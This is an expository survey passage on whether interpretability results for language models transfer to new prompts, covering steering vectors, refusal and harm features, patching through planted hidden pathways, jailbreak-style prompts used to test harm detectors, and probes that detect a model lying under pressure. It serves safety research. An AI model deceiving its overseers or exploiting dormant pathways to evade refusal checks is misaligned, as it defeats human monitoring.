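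Experiments on several prompt sources help only if the researcher combines their results sensibly. Averaging 55 and 25 gives 40, which is right for neither source. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, describes the usual practice of pooling studies as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". Pearl proposes taking from each study only the components it shares with the target population. For example, one prompt source might supply the effect on role-play and another the effect on coded requests.

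Researchers have an advantage over doctors because they can often repeat the ablation on the new prompts instead of using the formula. Transportability matters most when the new prompts do not exist yet, as is normally the case when preparing a model for release.

### Approximate transport

The classical theory gives no number in two common situations: when no formula exists, and when a formula exists but nobody has data from the new population to put into it. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) propose calculating a range instead.

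The method builds on causal abstraction, the study of maps between causal models that describe the same system, usually at different levels of detail. Here, the two models describe the old and new populations with the same variables and level of detail, and differ only in a few known mechanisms. The method is used to find a single map that turns the old population's behaviour under every intervention of interest into the new population's. An exact map would transport all the effects at once. If there isn't one, the best approximate map is used instead, and its remaining error gives an interval for each effect. The user has to specify how far the mechanisms might shift.

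The refusal example can illustrate such an interval with simple arithmetic, though the actual method is more elaborate. Suppose the researcher knows that 30 percent of the new requests will be direct, and allows the effect to shift by up to 15 points on direct requests and 5 points on role-play. The average effect then lies between 17 and 33 points. This narrowly misses the true value of 16, because the effect on direct requests fell by 30 points. Allowing for a 30-point shift on direct requests widens the interval to between 12.5 and 37.5, which contains the true value but is much less informative.

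Felekis and colleagues found the same dependence in tests on synthetic data and one ecological dataset. The intervals contained the true effect when the user allowed for a shift as large as the real one. Stating the expected direction of the shift in advance could make the intervals several times narrower. Their algorithm assumes linear relations with additive noise, so applying it to a language model would require further work. But it suggests that an intervention result would be better reported as a range that holds for a stated amount of change.

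### What frozen weights secure

Fixed weights do not guarantee that a feature's effect stays the same from one prompt to the next. To see why, write the model's output as $g(u, r)$, where $u$ is the feature's value and $r$ is everything else in the activations at that layer. The average effect of ablating the feature is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(0,r) - g(u,r)\right],$$

where the average runs over prompts. Frozen weights fix the function $g$. They do not fix $r$, which changes with every prompt.

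Suppose that a later layer makes the model refuse when the harm feature, plus a weapons feature, minus a fiction feature, comes to more than 0.5. Ablating the harm feature then has different effects on three prompts:

| Request | Harm | Weapons | Fiction | Total before | Total after | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison a dog | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | refuses, then answers |
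| Poison a dog, in a story | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 | answers both times |
| Build a bomb | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | refuses both times |

The harm feature has the same value on all three prompts, and the rule never changes. Someone who tested only plain requests about poison would conclude that refusal depends on this feature, while someone who tested only bomb requests would conclude that the feature has no influence on refusal.

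In a selection diagram for this case, the source of the prompts affects the activations but has no arrow to the output, so the complete activations satisfy the condition for transport. This is little help in practice, because applying the formula would require measuring the effect of ablation for every combination of activations that the new prompts produce, few of which will have occurred in the experiment. Researchers have to group prompts into types instead, and any grouping can hide a difference that matters, as "direct request" did.

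The effect would depend only on the feature's own value, and not on $r$, if the feature's contribution added to everything else, so that $g(u,r) = a(u) + b(r)$. Pearl and Bareinboim note that their conditions are a worst case, and that assumptions of this kind justify more transfers. We need experiments to find out how far a language model departs from additivity.

### Steering that works on some inputs and backfires on others

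The clearest early evidence came from steering vectors, directions that researchers add to activations to encourage a behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested them on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. To make a vector, they recorded the activation at the answer that showed the behaviour and at the answer that did not, and averaged the difference over many questions. They then added the vector, scaled by factors from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how steadily the model's preference moved towards the intended answer.

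In every set, the effect varied widely from question to question, and in several sets, steering moved the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. This was partly because the effect often depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels when they made the vectors. An experimenter can therefore show that a direction affects behaviour and still be wrong about what it represents.

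*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on 36 of these question sets with Llama 2 7B, using seven different prompt formats to make the vectors. Every format worked on average, but steering moved about a third of the questions in the wrong direction, ranging from 3 to 50 percent across the question sets. The formats also produced different vectors from the same questions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86.

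An average effect that combines helpful and harmful cases is especially sensitive to the choice of prompts. If steering raises the preference score by 3 on two thirds of the inputs and lowers it by 1.5 on the rest, the average gain is 1.5. If new data reverses those proportions, the average gain is zero, even though the effect on each kind of input has not changed.

Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and the vectors generally worked less well than on the original prompts. They transferred better between settings in which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, which fits the view that an effect holds near the prompts it was measured on. The relation was weak, however, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer. *Understanding Unreliability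 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarizes these tests as showing that the vectors generalize best when the model already shows the target behaviour without steering, which is when steering is least needed.

These experiments used older models and mostly questions with two possible answers. A steering vector is also an average over many examples, so it might mix several features. Single features from a sparse autoencoder might have steadier effects.

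### The shape of a feature's effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this view on Gemma 2 2B with three types of sparse autoencoder. For each feature, they took up to 64 texts where it was active, removed it, ran the rest of the model as usual, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature has a consistent effect, these changes should point in roughly the same direction across texts.

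Hoang and colleagues found that the features they tested almost never had effects along a single direction. They looked at features involved in recalling which country a city is in, where one might expect a steady effect. Across the three autoencoders, 10,632 such features had enough data to analyse, and only 25 had effects along a single direction. Between 14 and 36 percent, depending on the autoencoder, showed some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. The researchers also selected features for tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a rule given there. Only three of these 239 selections had effects along a single direction.

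The features strongly influenced the model, but they affected different tokens in different texts. In one task, the model had to learn arbitrary labels for words from the prompt. Ablating nine selected features together cut its accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left average accuracy at 93.6 percent.

This is a problem for descriptions that list the tokens a feature promotes. TokenChange labels, for instance, are based on an average over snippets. A feature that helps the model copy will promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another, and the average may show neither. The feature's function may still be quite stable, so a description of that function could generalize. "Promotes the word that followed last time" could be accurate in every text, even though the promoted word changes.

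The counts also depend on where Hoang and colleagues set their thresholds. Most of the 239 selections fitted none of their categories, but the effects may still have had a pattern. They studied one layer of one small model. Their finding is strong evidence against assuming that a feature pushes the output in one fixed direction, but weaker evidence about how well a more flexible description would do.

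### Patching that succeeds by the wrong route

The effects described so far are real but variable. Patching can also produce an effect through a part of the model that plays no role in its ordinary behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that the patched direction can combine a disconnected part, which varies with the concept but does not affect the output, with a dormant part, which can affect the output but hardly varies on ordinary text.

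Take an activation with two coordinates. The first is 1 on harmful requests and −1 on harmless ones, and no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but the model would refuse if it ever went above 0.5. An experimenter patches along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, using a harmful request as the source and a harmless one as the target. The activations are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so the patch gives

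$$(-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the model refuses the harmless request. The information about harmfulness came from the first coordinate and the effect on refusal came from the second, but the two are never connected when the model runs normally. The experimenter could therefore mistake the patched direction for the one through which harmfulness normally causes refusal. A description based on this patch would fail to explain refusals even on the prompts the experimenter used.

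Patches of this kind work by creating activations that ordinary text does not produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common interventions often create such activations. These activations are sometimes harmless because later layers ignore the unusual part, but at other times they switch on hidden pathways.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether experimenters can detect the harmful cases by measuring how unusual the altered activation is. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to tell which successful interventions had relied on them.

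Two measures of distance from normal activations did worse than chance on one task, choosing the right pronoun for a man or a woman. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.21 to 0.46, so interventions that used a planted pathway tended to look more normal than the others. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task. A better test held each unit later in the model within its range on ordinary text that leads to the same answer, then checked whether the intervention still worked. This gave AUROCs of 0.82 or more when the pathway drove individual units outside their normal range. When the pathway used only an unusual combination of normal values, AUROCs fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

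Planted pathways show that the error is possible, but not that it is common. Liu and Chen note that other researchers have disputed how often it arises in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. The figure was about 30 percent in one setting with Qwen2.5 7B, but there the researchers had used training to find a direction that gave the expected answer while excluding the directions most likely to be genuine. That is closer to a stress test than to normal practice. Checking for units outside their normal range could also have missed pathways that stay within it.

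Experimenters can compare an intervention's effects across token positions as well as measure how far it moves the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked three types of intervention on Gemma 3 and found that the altered activations stayed close to the originals, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Given Liu and Chen's results, this closeness alone is weak reassurance. But the interventions changed the activations by about the same amount at different token positions and had an effect at only one of them. It is therefore unlikely that they were simply disrupting the model, though they could still have activated a dormant pathway at that position.

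### Matching claims to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the limits of an intervention result as part of the claim. In their refusal example, researchers would not extend the result to new jailbreaks without further evidence. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the exact quantity they want to know (the estimand) and then check whether their method can determine it.

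They apply this to steering. If adding a vector reliably makes a model refuse, that establishes a way to control refusal, but not that the vector represents a refusal variable inside the model, because the vector might mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. To support the stronger claim, a researcher could show that the vector works across distributions and affects little else.

The last item on their checklist for authors is a statement of where the result applies. A result about subject-verb agreement in English in GPT-2 small, for example, would not extend to other languages or larger models. They defend this strictness against pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by their success on practical tasks.

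In their survey of published claims, 53.5 percent of the 185 claims they could score used language that suggested a higher rung of Pearl's ladder than the method could reach. Most were one rung too high, and 12.4 percent were two rungs too high, typically probing results described as what a model "encodes". The overall figure falls to 47 percent if one excuses phrases that may just be convention, such as calling a set of components "the circuit".

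The coding is too uncertain to support a precise figure. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations with human oversight, and seven language models then coded every claim again. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance, and alpha was 0.66 for what a method can establish but 0.56 for how strong a claim is. All seven models agreed on the strength of only about a third of the claims. Individual models judged from 34 to 66 percent of the claims too strong. Agreement on how confident to be in a judgment was close to chance, at 0.11.

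The definitions are also unsettled. The coding scheme places "encodes" on the highest rung of the ladder, but the checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim on the lowest rung. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the survey as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy.

The survey also provides little evidence about whether results hold on new prompts, because its score compares only the rung of the claim with the rung of the method. If researchers ablated a feature on a single dataset and claimed the same causal effect for all prompts, their paper would get a perfect score, because both the claim and the method are on the middle rung. Claims that overstate the range of prompts could therefore be more or less common than the survey's figures suggest.

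### Whether better-localized interventions transfer further

People who favour intervention-based descriptions can accept much of this evidence and attribute it to imprecise interventions. A vector that mixes refusal with the answer letter will have an effect that depends on the letter. An intervention that isolates the part of the model responsible for refusal should depend less on incidental details of the prompt and therefore transfer further.

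Some of the same studies support this reply. Braun and colleagues found that steering was stronger and backfired less often when the activation differences behind a vector pointed in similar directions, which suggests the vector had captured one coherent thing. Tan and colleagues found that vectors that worked well on the original prompts also tended to work well under changed instructions, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Liu and Chen made the search for a direction more reliable on GPT-2 by penalizing directions that caused abnormal activity later in the model. This reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent.

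The correlations in the steering study are encouraging, but they show only that some behaviours are easier to steer than others in both settings. That could be true whether or not the successful vectors are well localized. The changed prompts were also a fairly mild shift, because they asked the same questions with an added instruction.

Localization also cannot remove every dependence on context. In the example with the harm, weapons and fiction features, the experimenter ablated only the right feature, yet the effect still differed between a plain request and a story. The later layer combines that feature with others, and a more precise intervention would not change how it combines them. A description that includes the exception for stories would help, because a researcher could then measure how common stories are in new traffic and apply the transport formula.

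The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many such conditions a typical feature needs. If it needs only a few, researchers can find them and intervention results will generalize well, but if nearly every new source of prompts adds another, the results will hold only near the prompts they were measured on. Researchers could test this by repeating several interventions on the same behaviour, some better localized than others, with prompts from many sources. If the reply is right, the effects of the better-localized interventions should vary less from source to source.

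## The view that varied training data matter more than interventions

Researchers who prioritize varied data think the harm feature that responded to violent words failed because of its corpus. If the corpus had included many harmless questions from crime novelists and many mildly worded requests for help poisoning someone, a detector that relied on violent words would have done badly in training, and an ordinary classifier would have had to learn a better signal. On this view, a direction transfers to new text if its training data contained the right contrasts, and researchers can get those contrasts without altering activations.

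### Training for invariance

One way to use such contrasts is to tell the classifier which environment each example came from, so that it can look for what stays the same. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) turns this into a training rule, usually shortened to IRM. Invariant causal prediction tests sets of ready-made variables, which is hopeless with 131,000 features. IRM instead trains a model to build its own summary of the input. A representation $\phi$ produces the summary, a classifier $w$ makes a prediction from it, and $R^e(w\circ\phi)$ is the average error in environment $e$. The objective is

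$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The sum rewards accuracy. The constraint requires that one classifier, given the summary, be the best possible in every training environment. If the best way to predict from a summary differs between environments, the summary contains something unstable and the model must learn a different one.

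Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, works through an example from the original paper, which he co-wrote. It is another chain from $X_1$ to $Y$ to $X_2$, but now the environment sets the variance of both $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$. When that variance is 1, the best slope for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is 0.67, and when it is 4 the slope is 0.89. The slope for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ is 1 in both cases, so IRM keeps $X_1$ and drops $X_2$. Invariant causal prediction would reject $X_1$ as well, because the size of the prediction errors changes. IRM has a weaker requirement. With squared error, only the average value of $Y$ for a given summary must stay the same.

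Nobody can solve the full problem efficiently for a large network, so researchers approximate it. They multiply all the classifier's scores by a number $\eta$ and measure how fast the loss in each environment changes as $\eta$ moves away from 1. A rate of zero means that scaling the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. Training penalizes the square of this rate. The penalty covers only one way of improving the classifier, so it is much weaker than the constraint it replaces.

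IRM has not worked well. Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for it over ordinary training "was limited", and blames both the difficult optimization and how little information a single label contains. *When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues) reports one comparison in which IRM was 65.5 percent accurate in new environments, while a plain neural network was 80.9 percent accurate. IRM also trailed by 16 points in the environments it had trained on, so it had learned a weak predictor before any shift occurred. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two general reasons why invariance methods often perform worse. The available environments usually don't determine which predictors are invariant, and even when they do, the invariant ones may predict poorly.

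### Sixteen tasks where causal predictors lost

The problem might lie with the algorithms rather than with causal predictors themselves. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) avoided the algorithms by using published research to choose the causes by hand. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with natural environments, such as racial groups in the diabetes task. For that task, they classified education and past smoking as causes of diabetes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They classified obesity and diet as "arguably causal" because diabetes also changes what people eat and weigh. They then trained about 42,000 models on different selections of variables and compared their accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar environments.

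In all 16 tasks, the models that used every variable had the highest accuracy in the new environment, or matched it within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models that used only causes often did little more than predict the most common answer.

When the environment changed, accuracy dropped significantly less for the all-variable models than for the causal models in seven tasks, although a defender of causal predictors might expect them to start lower but lose less. The causal models had the smaller drop in one task, hospital mortality, where they predicted the most common answer every time.

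Five tasks included variables that are effects of the target. On their own, these variables predicted no better than a constant guess in the original environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

The specialized methods didn't help either. In the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run them, IRM and four related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal variables. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of six tasks, which fits its tendency to return none.

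Nastl and Hardt suggest an explanation. If two environments contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best classifier for one is also the best for the other, and using all the variables is the surest way to approximate that classifier. They think real datasets of this kind seldom meet the theory's assumptions, so they don't take their results to contradict it.

### What the defenders of causal predictors reply

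One reply is that the shifts were too mild. In the earlier example, the noise in an effect had to nearly triple before the cause became the better predictor, and Nastl and Hardt's own simulations agree that the shift must be strong. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate the point with a target that follows

$$y = ax + s\,b\,r + \text{noise},$$

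where $x$ is the causal variable, $r$ is a non-causal one, and $s$ is 1 in training. If $a$, $b$ and all the variances are 1, a model with both variables has an error of 1 and a model with only $x$ has an error of 2. When $s$ flips to −1, the error of the larger model rises to 5, while the other stays at 2.

The example supports causal explanations less than it seems to, because the formula adds $r$ directly to $y$, making $r$ as much a cause as $x$. The stable relation between $x$ and the target protects the smaller model.

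Machlanski and colleagues also argue that Nastl and Hardt picked the wrong causes. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many of the supposed causes, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had some of the least stable relations to the target, while many supposedly non-causal variables had hardly changed. Since a true causal mechanism should be stable, they infer that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables were interfering.

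This may well be right, but it weakens the practical case for preferring causes. If a researcher can call a variable causal only after checking that its relation to the target is stable, the check alone is enough to choose variables. The researcher could skip the causal label and keep every variable that passes, including effects of the target.

Reddy and colleagues favour the explanation about unmeasured variables. They show that if a hidden confounder changes between environments, a variable that is neither a cause nor an effect of the target can still help predict it, because the variable carries information about the confounder. In a language model, everything else in the activation acts as a hidden confounder for a single feature. A probe that reads the whole activation can pick up much of the information about that confounder that a description of one feature leaves out.

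Still, these tasks involve ordinary populations, where nobody was trying to fool the model the way jailbreak writers do. The study is good evidence against preferring causal predictors by default, but it provides only weak evidence about what happens when people attack the model.

### CARE: a shared direction and a remainder

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, tested a method that uses environment labels without discarding everything that varies across environments. CARE (Context-Aided Representation Extraction) starts from a set of prompts, each with its activation $h$ at the last token, a label such as harmful or harmless, and an environment such as plain or adversarial wording. It does not alter activations during training.

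CARE fits one direction $w_0$ for all environments and a further direction $w_z$ for each environment $z$. It keeps only the part of $w_z$ at right angles to $w_0$, which I will call the remainder, $w_z^\perp$, and rescales both to length 1. The score for a prompt is

$$c = \hat w_0\cdot h + \hat w_z^{\perp}\cdot h + b,$$

and a logistic function turns the score into a probability that the prompt is harmful.

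Suppose activations have two coordinates. Plainly worded requests lie at $(1,1)$ if harmful and $(-1,-1)$ if harmless, while adversarial requests lie at $(1,-1)$ if harmful and $(-1,1)$ if harmless. The shared direction is $(1,0)$, and the remainder is $(0,1)$ for plain prompts and $(0,-1)$ for adversarial ones. The second coordinate is informative in both environments, but its sign flips between them, so using it requires knowing which environment a prompt belongs to.

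Training balances up to three losses:

- The joint loss penalizes wrong predictions from the full score $c$ within each environment.
- The environment-signal loss requires each remainder to predict the label by itself, so that it doesn't end up as noise.
- An optional penalty pushes the shared direction to work equally well everywhere. It can be the IRM penalty, the variance of the loss across environments, or the gap between the worst environment and the average.

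On new data, a user scores prompts with the shared direction alone unless they know the environment, in which case they can add the remainder.

### Reversing the link between style and harm

For the refusal test, Karlekar and colleagues built training data in which style nearly gave away the answer. Of the harmless prompts, 95 percent had plain wording, and of the harmful ones, 95 percent used role-play, hypotheticals or obfuscation. They then tested each direction on prompts with the same link, with no link, and with the link reversed. A detector that recognized only style would score about 95, 50 and 5 percent. The results for the small chat model Gemma-2B were as follows:

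| Direction | Same link | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| IRM | 94.3% | 71.4% | 47.5% |
| CARE, shared direction | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| CARE, shared direction plus remainder | 96.7% | 70.4% | 43.4% |

The first and last columns give a rough estimate of each method's accuracy on the two kinds of prompt, assuming that accuracy on each kind is the same in every test. By this estimate, logistic regression got about 97 percent of the typical prompts right but only 44 percent of the exceptions, which are plainly worded harmful requests and harmless requests in jailbreak style. CARE's shared direction got about 92 percent of the typical prompts and 81 percent of the exceptions right.

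The remainders seem to encode the link between style and label. Adding them gave the best accuracy of the four while the link held and the worst when it reversed. A user who adds them therefore needs to know the environment and trust that harm is about as common there as before.

The gain was much smaller on another model. At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction's accuracy fell from 95.9 to 44.5 percent, which is below chance, while logistic regression's fell to 33.6 percent. By the same calculation, accuracy on the exceptions rose only from about 30 to 42 percent. At layer 15, the shared direction did slightly better, at 51.5 percent.

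Karlekar and colleagues also applied the refusal directions to 400 prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset not used in training. On Gemma-2B, the shared direction was 79.7 percent accurate, compared with 66.5 percent for the best competing method. On Qwen2.5-7B, it led by only three or four percentage points. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because WildGuard shares several authors with the training dataset and both divide prompts into plain and adversarial ones.

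A direction chosen for its effect on a model's behaviour can evidently be a poor detector. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues released a refusal direction for Gemma-2B that they had selected because steering with it changed the model's behaviour most. In Karlekar and colleagues' tests, it still changed behaviour strongly, but its accuracy at detecting harmful prompts was about 50 percent with or without the reversal. The exact size of the failure is hard to judge because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold.

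### One concept with several encodings

Karlekar and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a direction might fail to transfer. It might reflect a spurious correlation, such as the one between style and harm, or the model might encode the concept differently in different contexts, so that no single direction is right for all of them. More varied data fix the spurious correlation, because a classifier that relies on it starts making mistakes, but they don't fix the difference in encoding. If harm points along $(0,1)$ in one context and $(0,-1)$ in another, the two directions cancel when a classifier is trained on equal amounts of data from both.

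To check that CARE can tell these cases apart, Karlekar and colleagues planted known directions in real activations from GPT-2. When the two environments shared one direction, logistic regression and the best version of CARE were both 99.7 percent accurate after a reversal. When the environments had conflicting directions, logistic regression fell to 54.1 percent, while CARE with the correct remainder reached 96.4 percent. Karlekar and colleagues also scored prompts using the wrong environment's remainder. This made almost no difference in the shared case but greatly reduced accuracy in the conflicting one, so researchers can use the swap to test which case they have.

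Deception may be a natural example of a concept with several encodings. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B each factual statement under two system prompts, one asking for honesty and one for deceit, and trained probes to predict from the activations which prompt the model had received. They wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, evasion and forgery, and other pairs that varied only the phrasing. They tested the probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers.

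A probe built from a standard prompt pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain came on questions where the model is under pressure to lie about facts. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, worse than guessing, while a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

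The figure of 0.797 is biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe on the same dataset they scored it on. They therefore also split each dataset in half. The probe that scored best on one half also scored best on the other 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. They also generated new examples of each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 types, compared with 3 expected by chance. But several types were easily detected by many probes, and six of the probes gave almost interchangeable scores. Deception in this model probably has a shared component as well as some specific ones, much like the structure CARE assumes.

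Across the study's 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements for only 2.5 percent. This gap is partly expected, because the prompt pair supplies the labels. But it means that collecting statements on many more subjects would have helped very little, and that the training data need to vary in the contrast that defines the concept.

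When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each of the ten test datasets, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. The activations evidently contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers, and the original probes missed it because of their training data. This strongly supports the view that training data matter, although some of the near-perfect probes may have learned quirks of their datasets.

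Natarajan and colleagues did not alter any activations, but they did experiment on the input by setting the system prompt and holding the statement fixed. The approach is therefore only partly free of interventions.

### Who names the environments

Training on contrasts requires someone to know which contrasts matter. A researcher who never thinks of crime novelists won't collect their questions or treat those questions as a separate environment. Lopez-Paz calls the lack of a recipe for choosing environments a central obstacle, and quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who found the same difficulty in the social sciences.

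Karlekar and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem by giving CARE wrong environment labels. In a task about singular and plural subjects, they randomly flipped a growing share of the labels, up to half, at which point the labels carry no information. On the reversed test, the shared direction's accuracy fell from 77.6 to 75.0 percent on a Ministral model and rose from 83.5 to 88.0 percent on GPT-2. They take this as a sign that the shared direction is robust to labelling errors.

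Logistic regression, trained on the same kind of data, scored 7.2 and 19.2 percent on the reversed test in these two models. If CARE keeps nearly all of its advantage over logistic regression with meaningless labels, knowledge of the environments can't be the source of that advantage, at least in this task. Perhaps the rule that each direction must have length 1 stops the classifier from relying too heavily on the easiest clue. Whatever the reason, the result makes the objection about naming environments less pressing for CARE, but also makes CARE weaker evidence that environment labels help.

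Even with random labels, the data contain the exceptions. In the refusal task, about 25 of the 500 training prompts broke the link between style and harm, and without them no training rule could have separated the two. The data must include some examples from the environments that matter, even if the researcher does not name every environment.

A few labelled examples from the new environment can also help. Kostin and colleagues consider two groups of patients with different skin tones, where a researcher knows the causes of skin cancer but not whether a certain symptom looks the same in both groups. The researcher can fit one model with the symptom and one without it on plentiful data from the old group, then use a small sample from the new group to choose between them. For linear regression, they proved that the sample size needed is inversely proportional to the difference between the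 models' errors in the new group, if the old data are plentiful and the shift in the predictors is limited. Large shifts tend to increase this difference, so the researcher tends to need fewer examples when choosing the wrong model would add the most error.

The objection also applies to the other views, because researchers who ablate a feature and transport the result must also decide which differences between prompts matter.

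### Whether a successful test is enough

If nobody can list the right environments in advance, one response is to stop theorizing and judge each method by whether it works, an approach called pragmatic interpretability. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose proxy tasks, which are practical tests where success would mean progress towards the real goal, and go by the results. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error or the score of its labels would matter little. A pragmatist has no reason to prefer an intervention-based description to a probe unless it does better on the task.

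Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They list successes that did not hold when conditions changed, such as edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone paraphrases the question. They think that researchers doing safety-critical work must ask when a method "will stop working", and that they can use a theory of what the data can identify to work out which assumption to check.

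The refusal test shows why they worry. On data like the training data, logistic regression scored 94.5 percent and CARE's shared direction scored 91.0 percent. A pragmatist with only that test would have chosen the logistic regression direction, which later failed. The pragmatist can answer that the reversed test was a better proxy. But Karlekar and colleagues knew to run that test because thinking about causes had already led them to suspect that style was a confounder.

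Theory has not yet been much better at predicting when a method will stop working. Karlekar and colleagues proved that CARE recovers the correct shared direction under certain conditions, including that harmful and harmless prompts are equally common in every environment. They deliberately broke this condition in their training data, where 95 percent of the prompts in each environment were of one kind. CARE still worked on Gemma-2B but failed on Qwen2.5-7B, a difference the theorem does not predict.

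## Which kind of description stays accurate on new text

Activation-based descriptions have often failed when researchers tried them on new languages, scripts and subjects. Researchers have mostly scored intervention-based descriptions on the kind of text they were written from, so there is no comparable record for them. The failures of activation-based descriptions are therefore only weak evidence that intervention-based ones would do better.

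### One sentence in several versions

The problem is older than sparse autoencoders. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that a neuron's apparent meaning depended on which dataset the examples came from. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to describe features by their inputs alone.

A new dataset changes subject, style and wording at once, which makes it hard to tell what a description failed to cover. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, held the meaning fixed and changed only how it was written. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a simple rule converts one to the other without loss. Karne took 300 sentences from news reports, children's textbooks and travel guides, with professional translations into Russian and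 Serbian, and used the rule to convert the Serbian into its other alphabet. A language model then reworded every sentence, and native speakers corrected the rewordings where necessary.

Karne ran each version through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. The feature labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Claude Sonnet wrote them from the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

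A feature qualified for testing on a sentence only if it was active on both the English original and a reworded Russian translation. Those two texts differ in script, language and wording, so a feature that is active on both probably responds to the meaning. A language model also had to judge that the label described content and not, say, spelling. Karne then counted how often the feature was inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

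| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The same features were inactive on 77 to 96 percent of unrelated sentences, so they were still far more active on Serbian versions of the right sentence than on random text. But in layer 53 they were inactive on more than a third of the Cyrillic sentences, compared with one in fourteen of the English rewordings. Features in deeper layers were more reliable in English but less reliable in Serbian.

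Some of the gap between English and Serbian comes from how the features were selected. Each feature had to be active on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, which favored those languages, so Karne treats the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is cleaner because neither was used in the selection. In layer 53, features missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin version of the same sentences. If anything, selecting on Russian, which also uses Cyrillic, might have been expected to help the Cyrillic version.

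The most likely explanation is that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training. English makes up 40 to 45 percent of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian 6 to 7 percent, and Serbian less than 0.3 percent, and most Serbian text online is in Latin script. The miss rates rise in the same order, from English to Russian to Serbian. Karne could not test this explanation directly because nobody outside Google knows exactly what Gemma was trained on.

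The test is strict in that Karne looked only at the last token, so a feature that was active on the word for "mice" but had faded by the end of the sentence would count as a miss. A detector run on every token might catch it.

### Whether the label or the feature is at fault

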